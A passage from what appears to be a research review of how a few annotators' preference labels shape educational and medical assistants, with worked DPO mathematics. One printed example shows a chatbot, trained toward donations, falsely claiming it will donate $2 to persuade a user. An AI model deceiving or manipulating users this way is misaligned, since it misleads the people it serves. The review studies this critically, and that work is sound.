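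### Edits, school students and doctors

Two years earlier, in *AI-TA*, Hicke, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had trained a course assistant on preferences without asking anyone to compare two answers. They used eight semesters of posts from an introductory programming course at a public university in New Zealand. The posts came from Piazza, an online forum where students ask questions about their courses. Where somebody had edited an answer, they treated the final version as preferred to the first, which gave them 1,549 labels. Such labels take little work to collect and come from real questions. But an edit may improve an explanation, fix a typo or update a deadline, so the criterion behind each label is even less clear than with a click. Both students and instructors can post answers on Piazza, so some of the judges may have been students.

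One of the researchers then scored 180 answers, nine for each of 20 questions, on accuracy and usefulness. Usefulness meant practical value to an instructor or TA, including how natural, coherent and concise the answer was. An answer earned full marks if a TA would accept it with little or no revision. Students' reactions did not affect the scores.

On a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the two criteria, the basic model (Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters) scored 0.24. Training it to imitate past answers lowered the score to 0.11, because it began to make things up, and DPO raised it to 0.28. Letting the basic model look up passages in the course materials raised its score to 0.51. Adding imitation and DPO to the lookup gave 0.54, but 20 questions and one rater are too few to establish that gain. Hicke and colleagues acknowledge that they need more raters. They also had GPT-4 score the models'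 answers with the same rubric. Its scores showed no benefit from the lookup (0.57 with and without it), possibly because it could not tell which facts about the course were right.

An example from Hicke and colleagues shows how easily a pleasant answer can mislead a judge. A student asked whether long code would lose marks. The human answer advised simplifying it, since very long code is probably inefficient. The assistant's reply was longer and friendlier, and said the course had no such penalty. The researchers present this as a case where a model can surpass the human answer in thoroughness and positive tone. But the human answer never said that long code would go unpenalised, and a student who relied on the assistant's assurance could lose marks if it was wrong.

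In *Unipa-GPT*, Siragusa and Pirrone (2024) built an assistant for the University of Palermo to help secondary-school students choose a degree course. During an open day, two such students asked it 24 questions, 14 from one list and 10 from another that contained typos and search-style phrases. The researchers ran the questions through 12 configurations, which differed in the documents, the prompt and whether the model had received extra training. The students rated each answer "excellent", "good" or "bad", giving about 288 ratings. Each answer received only one rating, so agreement between the students could not be measured.

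Siragusa and Pirrone used these ratings to choose a configuration, not to train the model. The winner had 19 excellent answers, 1 good and 4 bad, while the runner-up had 18 excellent, 4 good and 2 bad. They decided by the number of excellent answers, and the winner's documents had also done best with the other prompt. They would have picked the runner-up if they had decided by the fewest bad answers, which might matter more to someone applying for a place. None of the versions with extra training got more than 14 excellent answers, and their replies tended to be long and repetitive.

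Siragusa and Pirrone later showed the chosen version to the public at a research festival, where visitors asked 165 questions and 31 people returned a feedback form. All but two of the ratings were very positive. But most of the 31 respondents were university students or professors, so the assistant's intended users had little part in this second round.

Zhang and An (2024), in *MedGo*, report far more judgements, collected for a Chinese medical model at Shanghai East Hospital. The model is based on Alibaba's general model Qwen2-72B. Doctors marked its replies to common clinical questions as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and about 10,000 of these labels were used for DPO. Zhang and An don't state how many doctors took part, what counted as acceptable, or whether two doctors judged the same reply. They also don't explain how they turned labels on single replies into the pairs that DPO needs.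 When two replies are both acceptable, the labels don't show which is better.

MedGo correctly answered 78.6% of 15,000 multiple-choice questions about clinical practice, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 65.3% for the original Qwen2 model. We can't attribute the gain to the doctors' labels, because the developers had also trained MedGo on 14 billion tokens of medical text and a large set of example answers. The developers took more care to secure agreement on the test questions than on the labels. Two medical students checked every option in the test questions, and a senior physician settled their disagreements. The hospital's doctors now use MedGo and send back about 1,000 pieces of feedback a day, so every ten days they produce as many judgements as the original training used. Zhang and An mention no judgements by patients.

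### Documents and example answers instead of labels

Some institutions shape an assistant without preference labels. In *TAMUSA-Chat*, Alsmadi and Alsobeh (2026) collected 3,847 public web pages and 412 documents from Texas A&M University–San Antonio and turned them into 8,932 questions with model answers. Some questions came from the university's FAQs. Others were proposed by a template or a language model and checked by people. Subject experts reviewed the source material for accuracy and sensitive content.

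The staff who wrote the web pages thus set the standard without seeing the assistant. This has an advantage over using a small panel, because a university has usually approved what it publishes. But web pages are poor models for a conversation with a worried student, and they leave out whatever the university prefers not to publish, which may include how often petitions succeed.

Alsmadi and Alsobeh report no human ratings of the assistant's answers. In the one exchange they show, the assistant responds to a question about the requirements for a dual degree with a vague sentence about a three-year degree and a list of other programmes, including a bachelor's degree in medicine. This poor answer doesn't prove that documents are worse than labels, because their main experiments used a model with 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth the size of the one in the probability course. A model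 that small would probably struggle with any kind of training data.

PeteChat, a tutor for programming courses at Purdue University, is closer to the invented university's plan. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tutor, Not Solver*, trained a Llama 3 model on about 1,000 example answers and materials such as syllabi, lecture notes and past exams, so that its help would match "the instructors' expectations". Four people then reviewed a prototype in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes: two TAs, a user-experience expert and a software developer from the project's team. The TAs also rated the accuracy of sample answers. Li and colleagues used these sessions to guide the design and did not calculate agreement. They began work on preference training in late 2025 but have not yet reported its data.

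No instructor took part in the four sessions, so the developers learned what instructors expected from course materials and from TAs who knew the instructors' policies. Li and colleagues write that instructors wanted a "tutor tone", but they report this among the sessions' findings from the developer and the user-experience expert. Instructors may have expressed this wish at another time, although those interviewed for *Bespoke Bots* (2026) about customised chatbots ranked tone among their lowest priorities. The misattribution that Coyne warns about can arise in this way, without any intent to mislead, when a few people close to a project describe what a larger group expects and their description is taken for the group's own view.

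### Staff in place of users

Staff do so much of the judging partly because they are users themselves. A TA works with the drafts in the probability course, and a doctor consults MedGo when making her own decisions. *Enhancing Admission Inquiry Responses with Fine-Tuned Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for admissions offices, where staff would review and edit a model's replies before sending them to applicants. Training on staff preferences makes sense in such cases because the person who judges the text also takes responsibility for sending it.

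The invented university's assistant answers students directly, which weakens the comparison with the probability course. In that course, imperfect drafts were tolerable because a TA could replace any she disliked, and she did so about half the time or more. A university that copies the training method without the TA would send such drafts straight to students.

Staff can judge a student's interests better than the student can in the moment. PeteChat's TAs wanted it to refuse complete homework solutions and give hints instead, because they had seen homework scores rise above 95% while exam results fell. But in conversations from before the tutor had such limits, 7% of students' messages asked for a direct answer, and 22% of those about homework tested what the system would allow.

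But the same TAs also asked for features that serve the staff. They complained about students who demand a regrade without giving a reason, so PeteChat's design makes students read an explanation of their lost marks and argue their case before it offers them a human TA. The TAs also wanted answers about deadlines to tell students to check the syllabus, partly so that nobody could blame the instructor for outdated information. Both features may help students too, for instance by teaching them how the marking works. Under the duty of loyalty that Lange describes, the university would have to show that the features do help students. Its only evidence from these sessions is the opinion of the TAs, whose own work the features reduce.

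Staff and students can also differ on whether a chatbot should handle a task at all. In *Integrating Generative AI-enhanced Cognitive Systems in Higher Education* (2026), a survey of 61 staff and 37 students, the staff appeared more open to chatbots for various kinds of support. But the survey asked students whether they would prefer a chatbot to a person, while it asked staff whether they would prefer *their students* to use one. The sample is also small, and 16% of the students skipped the question, compared with 7% of the staff.

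Developers can ask users directly. In *hoBIT*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a preference study of an advising chatbot for a college at Korea University, and its target users preferred the new version to the alternatives. They built it because the right answer to an advising question often depends on a student's department, year of entry and degree programme. This is a problem for any panel, since a reply that is better for one student may be wrong for another who asks in the same words. Developers can also train an assistant without either group's preferences, as *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) does by using predictions of how students will respond.

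Users such as school students can tell whether an answer is clear, but they may not notice that it is wrong, because they are asking about facts they don't know. Siragusa and Pirrone warn that Unipa-GPT writes such fluent Italian that an uninformed person can easily take a wrong answer for a true one. When they asked one version for the first-year subjects in medicine, some of the subjects it listed were plausible but wrong.

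None of these studies had staff and users judge the same answers, so they don't show how often a TA and her students would choose the same reply, or whether staff preferences are a good substitute for users' preferences. None reported having the people who set the institution's policy check the assistant's answers, so the labels could have taught a model to follow staff habits that depart from the rules.

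### The systems side by side

In the table, "not stated" marks information that the developers do not give.

| System | Who judged | Criteria | Labels or ratings | Did students, applicants or patients judge? | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-TA, Hicke and colleagues | Whoever edited forum answers; one researcher scored the models | Edits: none given. Scores: accuracy, usefulness to staff | 1,549 inferred labels; 180 scored answers | Possibly some, as editors | None, one rater | 0.54 with lookup, imitation and DPO; 0.51 with lookup alone |
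| Unipa-GPT, Siragusa and Pirrone | Two school students; later 31 festival visitors | Excellent, good or bad | About 288 ratings; 31 forms; none used for training | Yes | Not stated | 19 of 24 answers excellent in the chosen version |
| MedGo, Zhang and An | Hospital doctors, number not stated | Acceptable or unacceptable, definition not stated | About 10,000 labels | Not stated | Not stated for the labels | 78.6% on a clinical test, against 65.3% for the original model |
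| Feedback tool, Woodrow and colleagues | 15 and 13 TAs; ten current or former staff in the blind comparison | TAs: own preference. Evaluators: insightfulness, naturalness, own preference | 1,408 labels per round on average | No | Not stated | Staff preferred it to GPT-4o, 56.8% to 40.2% |
| TAMUSA-Chat, Alsmadi and Alsobeh | Experts reviewed the source material, number not stated | Accuracy, suitability for training | No preference labels; 8,932 example answers | Not stated | Not stated | No human ratings of its answers |
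| PeteChat, Li and colleagues | Two TAs, one developer, one user-experience expert | Accuracy, helpfulness, usability | Four sessions; preference data not yet reported | No | Not calculated for the sessions | Eight design principles; no measured effect on learning |

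## How do a few annotators come to define conciseness and engagement?

MedGo's developers did not report what made a reply "acceptable" to the doctors who labelled it. Even when annotators agree on more specific criteria, such as that a good reply is concise and engaging, they may disagree about what these words mean and how much each matters.

A criterion such as conciseness shapes an assistant through three decisions. First, whoever writes the annotation guidelines lists it as a quality to judge, or an annotator decides on her own to consider it. Each annotator then decides what the word means and how much it counts when the more concise reply is worse in some other way. When she picks a reply, the label records only that choice.

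### Same scores, different winners

Call the short reply to the statistics student A and the long one B. Suppose that everyone accepts the same scores out of 5. A gets 5 for conciseness, 2 for completeness and 3 for engagement, while B gets 2, 5 and 4. The annotators differ only in their weights, meaning the share of the overall judgement that each gives to a criterion. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives these totals:

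| Judge | Conciseness | Completeness | Engagement | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | A |
| Adviser | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | B |
| Communications officer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | A |
| Student | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 4.1 | B |

The university's panel prefers A, the short reply, by two to one. If a student replaces the communications officer, the panel prefers B by two to one, even though no one has changed a score. In practice, only one person labels each pair. If the university assigns pairs like this one at random, about two-thirds of the labels will favour A with the present panel, and about one-third with the student on it.

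Only the differences between the two replies matter. A leads by 3 points on conciseness and trails by 3 on completeness and 1 on engagement, so an annotator chooses A when

$$3\,w_{\text{conciseness}}-3\,w_{\text{completeness}}-w_{\text{engagement}}>0.$$

If the replies are equal on a criterion, it can't affect which one the annotator prefers, however much she cares about it. The registrar may value accuracy above everything else, but both replies give the same correct deadline, so her label carries no information about accuracy.

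The registrar and the communications officer also arrive at identical totals for different reasons, so even a scale for strength of preference would not tell them apart. If two replies were equally short, but one scored 2 points higher for completeness and the other 2 points higher for engagement, the registrar would choose the more complete reply and the communications officer the more engaging one.

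Changing what a criterion means can reverse the result as easily as changing the weights. If the annotators take conciseness to mean a lack of padding rather than brevity, B's score for it might rise from 2 to 4, and all three would then choose B. Changing the list of criteria can also reverse the result. Suppose the guidelines add warmth, on which A scores 1 and B scores 5. If each annotator gives warmth a fifth of the total weight and shrinks her other weights in proportion, all three again choose B.

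Real annotators don't do these sums, and some criteria work more like thresholds, since no amount of warmth makes up for a wrong deadline. But the example shows that if the panel switches from A to B, one can't tell from the labels whether its members changed their priorities, their definitions or their list of criteria.

### Annotators as judges

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the term *alignment discretion* for the latitude annotators have to decide which output is better or safer. They compare it to the discretion of judges, using the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules and principles. A rule either applies to a case or doesn't, whereas principles have weight, and a judge must balance them when they conflict. An annotator must similarly balance helpfulness against safety when the more helpful reply is also the riskier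 one.

Annotation lacks safeguards that courts have. Courts build up precedents slowly, case by case, and judges normally have to give reasons for their decisions, which other judges can review and correct. Annotators make thousands of small decisions by clicking, without having to give reasons and usually without review, and a deployed model can repeat the result in millions of conversations.

To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues compare an annotator's overall choice with what each principle on a list would recommend. For two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $p_a$ be 1 if annotator $a$ prefers $y_1$, −1 if she prefers $y_2$ and 0 if she is indifferent. Let $p_c$ be 1 if $y_1$ satisfies principle $c$ better, −1 if $y_2$ does and 0 if there is no clear difference. Every pair then falls into one of three cases:

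- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours one reply and none favours the other. The annotator needs no discretion.
- *Conflict*: some principles favour one reply and some the other, so the annotator has to weigh them.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either reply, so the annotator's choice rests on something that isn't on the list.

The pair of replies to the statistics student is a case of conflict, because conciseness favours A while completeness and engagement favour B.

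*Discretion arbitrariness* is how often an annotator goes against a consensus:

$$\mathrm{DA}(a)=\Pr\big(p_a\,p_c=-1\text{ for some }c\;\big|\;\text{consensus},\;p_a\neq 0\big)$$

*Principle supremacy* is how often she sides with principle $c$ when it conflicts with principle $c'$:

$$\mathrm{PS}_{c>c'}(a)=\Pr\big(p_a\,p_c=1\;\big|\;p_c\,p_{c'}=-1,\;p_a\neq 0\big)$$

The registrar's click on A counts once for conciseness over completeness and once for conciseness over engagement. Buyl and colleagues then fit a priority weight $w_c$ for each principle so that $\sigma(w_c-w_{c'})$ is as close as possible to the observed supremacies. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to principles instead of answers. The last metric, *discretion discrepancy*, is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite order, from 0% for identical rankings to 100% for reversed ones.

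Buyl and colleagues applied these metrics to two public datasets of human safety labels, Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf. Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind it, so the researchers borrowed 21 from the Collective Constitutional AI project and had GPT-4o judge which reply better satisfied each one.

Principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either the principles agreed or none favoured one reply. Human annotators went against the principles' consensus 28.9% of the time on hh-rlhf and 14.4% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF. When principles conflicted on hh-rlhf, the annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low, as one would expect in labels about harmlessness, though no principle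 took priority in every conflict.

PKU-SafeRLHF also has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, which help show what its annotators meant by "better". The priorities behind the general labels differed from those behind the helpfulness labels on 25.6% of pairs of principles, and from those behind the safety labels on 32.1%. The annotators may have leaned towards helpfulness when they judged overall quality, but this is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points.

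The researchers also measured models. In the table, "discrepancy" is the difference from the human annotators' ranking of principles.

| Judge | Against consensus, hh-rlhf | Against consensus, PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model, Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model, Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
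| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models picked up the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with those reward models did not. Buyl and colleagues write that Llama-3 and Mistral went against the consensus over half the time. This is wrong for Mistral on hh-rlhf, where their own figure is about 9%. They tested the language models by asking them to choose between two replies. A small model may do this badly and still write replies that the annotators would like.

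The 28.9% is better understood as the share of choices by Anthropic's annotators that this list of 21 principles does not explain than as the share that were arbitrary. The annotators had never seen the principles. A consensus can rest on a single principle if the other 20 favour neither reply, and it depends on GPT-4o's reading of that principle. GPT-4o itself almost never went against the consensus, because it was mostly agreeing with its own judgements. An annotator who rejected a rambling answer would count as arbitrary if nothing on the list concerned length.

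Buyl and colleagues also treat each dataset's annotators as a single person, so their metrics don't show how one annotator differs from another. The invented university could calculate the metrics separately for each panel member. Its 1,000 labels per person would leave few for each of the 210 pairs among 21 principles, but might be enough for the three pairs among conciseness, completeness and engagement. The university could then find that the registrar and the communications officer choose the short reply for different reasons. However, someone would first have to judge every pair of replies on each criterion separately, which also takes discretion.

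### Shared definitions, separate verdicts

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hired 35 people with teaching experience to compare human tutors with an AI tutor. The annotators separately judged engagement, empathy, conciseness and scaffolding (helping a student to reach the answer herself) in 210 pairs of conversations about school mathematics problems. Each annotator judged 30 pairs without knowing that an AI was involved, and five annotators judged each pair.

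Here the researchers chose the qualities. They took engagement, empathy and scaffolding from earlier work on good teaching and tutoring. They added conciseness because a tutor might do well on the other qualities by making conversations extremely long. The three works they mainly relied on do not treat conciseness as important.

The instructions defined conciseness differently from its everyday sense, telling annotators to choose the tutor who was "making better progress" with the problem. The AI tutor did better on this criterion, although its full conversations contained more messages than the human tutor's in 135 cases and fewer in only 68. These results are compatible because annotators were judging progress and saw only the first five turns of each conversation. But a dean who read only that the AI tutor was "more concise" would probably expect shorter conversations.

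All the annotators had read the same definitions, with examples of good and bad tutoring, but they often disagreed. The five annotators in each group judged the same 30 pairs. For each criterion, the table takes the group that disagreed most and compares the highest and lowest number of times an annotator in it preferred the AI tutor.

| Criterion | Highest count | Lowest count |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 27 | 12 |
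| Engagement | 24 | 8 |
| Empathy | 23 | 6 |
| Scaffolding | 27 | 12 |

These are the widest gaps among seven groups. If five people tossed a coin for each of 30 pairs, their highest and lowest counts of heads would typically differ by about 6, and many of the other groups show gaps not much larger than that. Gaps of 15 to 17 are far too wide to be due to chance, so at least some annotators had clearly different standards. An institution that had hired just one person to judge those 30 pairs on engagement could have concluded that the AI tutor was much more engaging or much less engaging, depending on whom it hired.

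Pal Chowdhury and colleagues report that 28 of the 35 annotators (80%) preferred the AI tutor more often on empathy, but their own breakdown shows that five of those 28 split their choices evenly.

Annotators' agreement on individual pairs was low for every criterion. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from 0.11 for conciseness to 0.25 for empathy. One person's verdicts on different criteria agreed more than different people's verdicts on the same criterion, although the researchers offer this calculation only as an illustration. It suggests that some annotators formed an overall preference for one tutor and applied it to all four criteria. If so, asking about four criteria instead of which tutor was better overall added less information than it appears to.

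Tutors and judges may also have meant different things by scaffolding. During the original conversations, the human tutors recorded the purpose of each message they sent. The AI tutor's average lead on scaffolding, on a scale from −5 to 5, was 0.18 in excerpts with one message meant as scaffolding and 1.28 in excerpts with three. Either the human tutors were bad at scaffolding, or the judges did not recognise what they were doing as scaffolding.

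These instructions were fairly detailed, so the vagueness that Coyne blames for fragmentation can't be the whole explanation. The short excerpts probably added noise. The researchers also hired the annotators through Prolific, a recruitment site that does not verify teaching experience, and the annotators did not know one another. Colleagues who share students, training and rules might agree more.

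### Colleagues who want different replies

Eight such colleagues took part in *AdvisorX* (Jiang, Haroon et al., 2026), a study of a system that drafts replies for academic advisers. The researchers interviewed four faculty and four staff advisers in the computer science department of a private US university. Each adviser reviewed drafts for the same four student questions.

Two of the faculty advisers tended to find the drafts too wordy on all four questions, while two of the staff advisers more often wanted detail. One of these staff advisers argued that a student "probably needs that information and doesn't realize it", which is a claim about students' needs as much as taste. The disagreement may also reflect the advisers' jobs, because the staff specialise in university-wide policy and the faculty in careers and course choice. Someone who knows the policies well can see which one a student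 is about to overlook. With only two people named on each side, the study can't establish that the two professions differ.

The advisers' priorities also changed with the question. When the system had no answer, most of them wanted a short reply, including one staff adviser who otherwise liked detail. No fixed set of weights, like the registrar's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, would describe her choices.

On a question from a student who might fail a course, half of the advisers found the draft's tone inadequate. One called it flat and wanted more urgency, while another wanted to ask what had gone wrong for the student that semester before explaining any rules. If they had been annotators, both might have rejected the draft, and their identical labels would not have shown that they wanted different replacements. Advisers also applied personal standards to accuracy, and some marked drafts as incorrect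 because they contained hedges such as "may".

Jiang and colleagues propose settings that let each adviser adjust the length and tone of drafts. Such settings make sense when an adviser reviews a draft before the student sees it. The invented university's assistant has no adviser in between, so it would have to let students adjust the settings themselves or give everyone the same style.

*Bespoke Bots* interviewed ten university instructors, who sorted ten kinds of chatbot customisation by importance, with room for only three in the top category. Six put course materials in that category, and six put teaching strategy there. Only one did so for persona and tone, which seven rated low or not important. Nobody gave the format of the content a high rating. These ratings might make it appear a minor problem that a few annotators define conciseness and engagement.

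But the instructors were ranking what they wanted to customise, not what makes one answer better than another. One who rated persona and tone "not important" still felt strongly that the tone should be neutral, because he feared that students would form relationships with an AI instead of with other people. Limits on length belonged to a separate category, constraints and guardrails, which nine of the ten instructors rated high or medium. The study therefore doesn't show that instructors are indifferent to tone, let alone length.

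If instructors do care most about course content and teaching strategy, comparison labels may give too much weight to length and tone. Two drafts from the same model often contain the same facts and differ mainly in those two respects, so even annotators who consider length minor will decide many pairs by it. Training can then exaggerate this preference.

### What engagement can mean

Engagement is harder to define than conciseness because the word can describe the reply, the conversation or the user. According to *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), what counts as engagement depends on the setting. Conversation length is a reasonable sign of it in casual chat, but in emotional support it matters more whether users express their feelings and recognise their problems.

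When the communications officer gives the long reply 4 for engagement and the short one 3, she is probably rating the long reply's friendlier tone. If engagement meant a longer conversation, the short reply might score higher, because the student would have to come back to ask about her transcript. If it meant more effort from the student, neither reply would score well, and one that asked her why she wants to drop the course would be better. A university may want a tutor to make students work harder, but a student looking up a deadline should have to do as little as possible.

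In experiments, too, ratings for one of these meanings can rise without a clear rise in another. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) had participants discuss with a chatbot whether career success or work-life balance mattered more to them. One version of the chatbot only asked questions, and another combined questions with advice. Twelve raters later read some of these conversations without knowing which version was used. On a seven-point scale, they rated the combined version's questions 0.49 points higher for enthusiasm about hearing the user's answer. They rated the users' effort only 0.10 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

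Two other raters had counted the reasons participants gave for their decisions, and found significantly more with the combined version than with the question-only version. Participants' own ratings of how deeply they had thought showed no significant difference. So the combined chatbot was more engaging by its tone and the number of reasons it drew out, but not detectably so by users' apparent effort or their own ratings. A university's choice among these measures would largely determine which chatbot it called engaging.

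Wang and colleagues defined engagement by how a conversation ends. In emotional support conversations, they counted a user as engaged if she had no negative thoughts or feelings left to express at the end. In conversations meant to persuade people to donate to charity, they measured engagement by the size of the donation, up to $2.

They produced preference labels for these goals without asking annotators. A second model played the user, and a search procedure tried different replies and continued the conversation from each one. The reply that more often led to the desired ending was labeled as preferred. Training with DPO on these labels and on further pairs ranked by a reward model raised the share of engaged users from 64% to 80% and the average donation from $0.58 to $1.29. Conversation length, the measure of engagement used for casual chat, stayed about the same. These users were simulated,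 however. In a one-week trial with five real people, the trained support model scored 7.4 out of 10 for supportiveness and the untrained one 7.0, based on 19 conversations.

To check the labels, Wang and colleagues had two annotators rank 160 pairs for each task. Fleiss's kappa was 0.67 for emotional support and 0.59 for the charity task. Both figures include the search procedure as a third annotator, so they don't show how often the two people agreed with each other. When the two people ranked a pair differently from the procedure, they had often called it a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators could not foresee how the conversation would develop.

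This is only a guess, since the two replies may have been equally good and the procedure may have preferred one because of a chance turn in the simulated conversation. But any criterion that concerns a reply's later effects is hard to judge. An annotator can see how long a reply is, but has to predict whether it will keep a student thinking. She may well fall back on visible signs such as a cheerful opening or a question at the end.

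What annotators could see also affected the ratings of engagement in the tutor comparison. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues told annotators that an engaging tutor responds to the student's particular difficulty, and asked them to judge the tutor's messages rather than the student's. When the AI tutor continued from a student's partly correct solution, it led by an average of 1.42 on the scale from −5 to 5. When it ignored the student's solution and started afresh, the human tutor led by 0.84. The researchers think this happened because annotators could not see the student's solution and so saw no reason for a fresh start. An automated measure of how much a tutor builds on what the student has just said had almost no correlation with the annotators' ratings (0.06), but it left out the opening message, where the fresh start takes place.

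Defining engagement by its outcome avoids the need for prediction but can reward replies that are false or bad for the user. In one of the charity conversations that Wang and colleagues print, the simulated user thanks the assistant for its information. The rejected reply is "You're welcome!" In the chosen reply, the assistant says it thinks it will donate $2 and asks whether the user would do the same. This may raise more money, but it is false because a chatbot has no money to donate. Annotators who followed the instruction to favour replies that increase the willingness to donate would have to choose it anyway. A university could make the same mistake if it measured engagement by how many students stay enrolled. Its assistant might then learn to talk students out of withdrawing from courses they would be better off leaving.

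## What does the model learn from a few people's labels?

On pairs like the statistics one, about two-thirds of the labels from the invented university's current panel favour A, the short reply, and the rest favour B, the long reply that the adviser prefers. With the values of $\beta$ that developers usually choose, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained assistant writes short replies almost every time, rather than about two-thirds of the time.

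### From two-thirds to almost always

Let $p$ be the share of labels that favour A. Let $s$ be the amount by which training shifts the log-odds of A against B, which are the natural logarithm of the odds that the model writes A rather than B. In the notation of the DPO loss, $s=\log g(A)-\log g(B)$. Each label for A adds $-\log\sigma(\beta s)$ to the loss and each label for B adds $-\log\sigma(-\beta s)$, so the average and its slope are

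$$L(s)=-p\log\sigma(\beta s)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta s),\qquad \frac{dL}{ds}=\beta\big(\sigma(\beta s)-p\big).$$

The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means $\sigma(\beta s)=p$. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Training therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. With $p=2/3$, the fraction $\frac{p}{1-p}$ is 2. If the reference model was equally likely to write either reply, the odds become 2 to 1 when $\beta=1$ and $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, when $\beta=0.1$. At 1,024 to 1, the trained model writes the adviser's preferred reply about once in a thousand answers.

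One can check this by comparing the weights DPO gives individual labels, which are larger for labels that contradict the model's current preference. When the model favors A over B by 1,024 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, each label for B has a weight of 2/3 and each label for A has a weight of 1/3. There are twice as many labels for A, so the two sides balance. At any smaller gap, the labels for A have more total weight.

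The table shows the odds of A against B at the optimum, starting from even odds.

| Labels for A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 7 to 1 | about 500 million to 1 |
| Two-thirds | 2 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | about $10^{30}$ to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 | about $10^{60}$ to 1 |

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent result for both RLHF and DPO, and give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of $\beta$.

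The formula assumes that only two replies exist, that training reaches the optimum, and that each choice has many labels. None of these assumptions quite holds at the university. Its model can write many variants of both replies, and developers usually stop training well before the optimum. Each pair also has just one label, so the two-thirds split exists only across similar pairs. The formula applies only if the model treats those pairs alike, which is plausible because nothing in a prompt shows who will label it.

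The result also depends on how likely the reference model was to give each reply before training on the labels. If it writes the long reply 99% of the time and $\beta=1$, the same two-thirds majority for the short reply raises its share only from 1% to 2%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a lopsided reference model leaves one answer with almost no chance whatever the labels favour. It reports such collapse in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The adviser's colleagues can therefore outvote her, and the starting model's training by the company that made it can outweigh the labels of all three.

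Slocum and colleagues propose a version of DPO with separate settings for closeness to the reference model and for variety in the replies. In theory, one choice of settings makes the model's replies match the split in the labels, apart from the reference model's influence. In their experiments, a setting between that and standard DPO worked best, because quality fell when they increased variety too much. Matching the split would also be an odd goal for the university, because it would send the long reply to a random third of students, not necessarily the third who want it.

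### Taking a vote first

Suppose the university tries to clean the data by having all three annotators label every pair and training only on the majority's choice. This makes the sharpening worse. On pairs like this one, A now wins every time, so $p=1$ and the formula gives an infinite shift. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta s)$, which keeps falling as $s$ grows. At odds of 1,024 to 1, the gradient from a label for A is still two-thirds as large as it was when training began, and there are no labels for B to counteract it.

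*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that $\beta$ then fails to keep the model near its reference, because the scores implied by the labels are infinite. How far the model moves depends on when the developer stops training and on the size of the training steps, not on how strong the panel's preferences were. Using a single label per pair carries the same risk if the model memorizes each pair instead of learning what similar pairs have in common.

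The university could instead keep all three labels, two for A and one for B, which restores the finite limit. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) calls such records of the split "soft labels" and reports that they have improved predictions in several settings. The university could also use identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO whose squared loss discourages large shifts, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains. If the model starts at even odds between A and B and IPO's own $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the odds for A are about 148 to 1 with a unanimous panel and 5 to 1 with a two-thirds majority.

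Some evidence from another task suggests that majority voting does harm. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) links majority labels in a hate-speech dataset to models that are overconfident on the posts that divided annotators. The paper presents its extension to RLHF as a hypothesis. It also notes that a 2–1 split could just mean that one annotator misread the post, in which case it is right to outvote her.

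### Slips and shared leanings

Whether a small panel's errors cancel out depends on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose the university's annotators would choose A 88% of the time if they were careful, but click the wrong button on one pair in ten, regardless of which reply they meant to choose. About 80% of their labels then favour A. Collecting more labels makes this figure more precise. The slips make the preference look weaker but never reverse it. Robust DPO can correct for this if the developer knows the rate of slips, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 5% to 20% in most real data.

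Sharpening is even useful when disagreements come from labeling mistakes, because it suppresses the mistakes as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues make this point about the hh-rlhf dataset, where raters disagree 37% of the time and much of the variation is thought to be noise.

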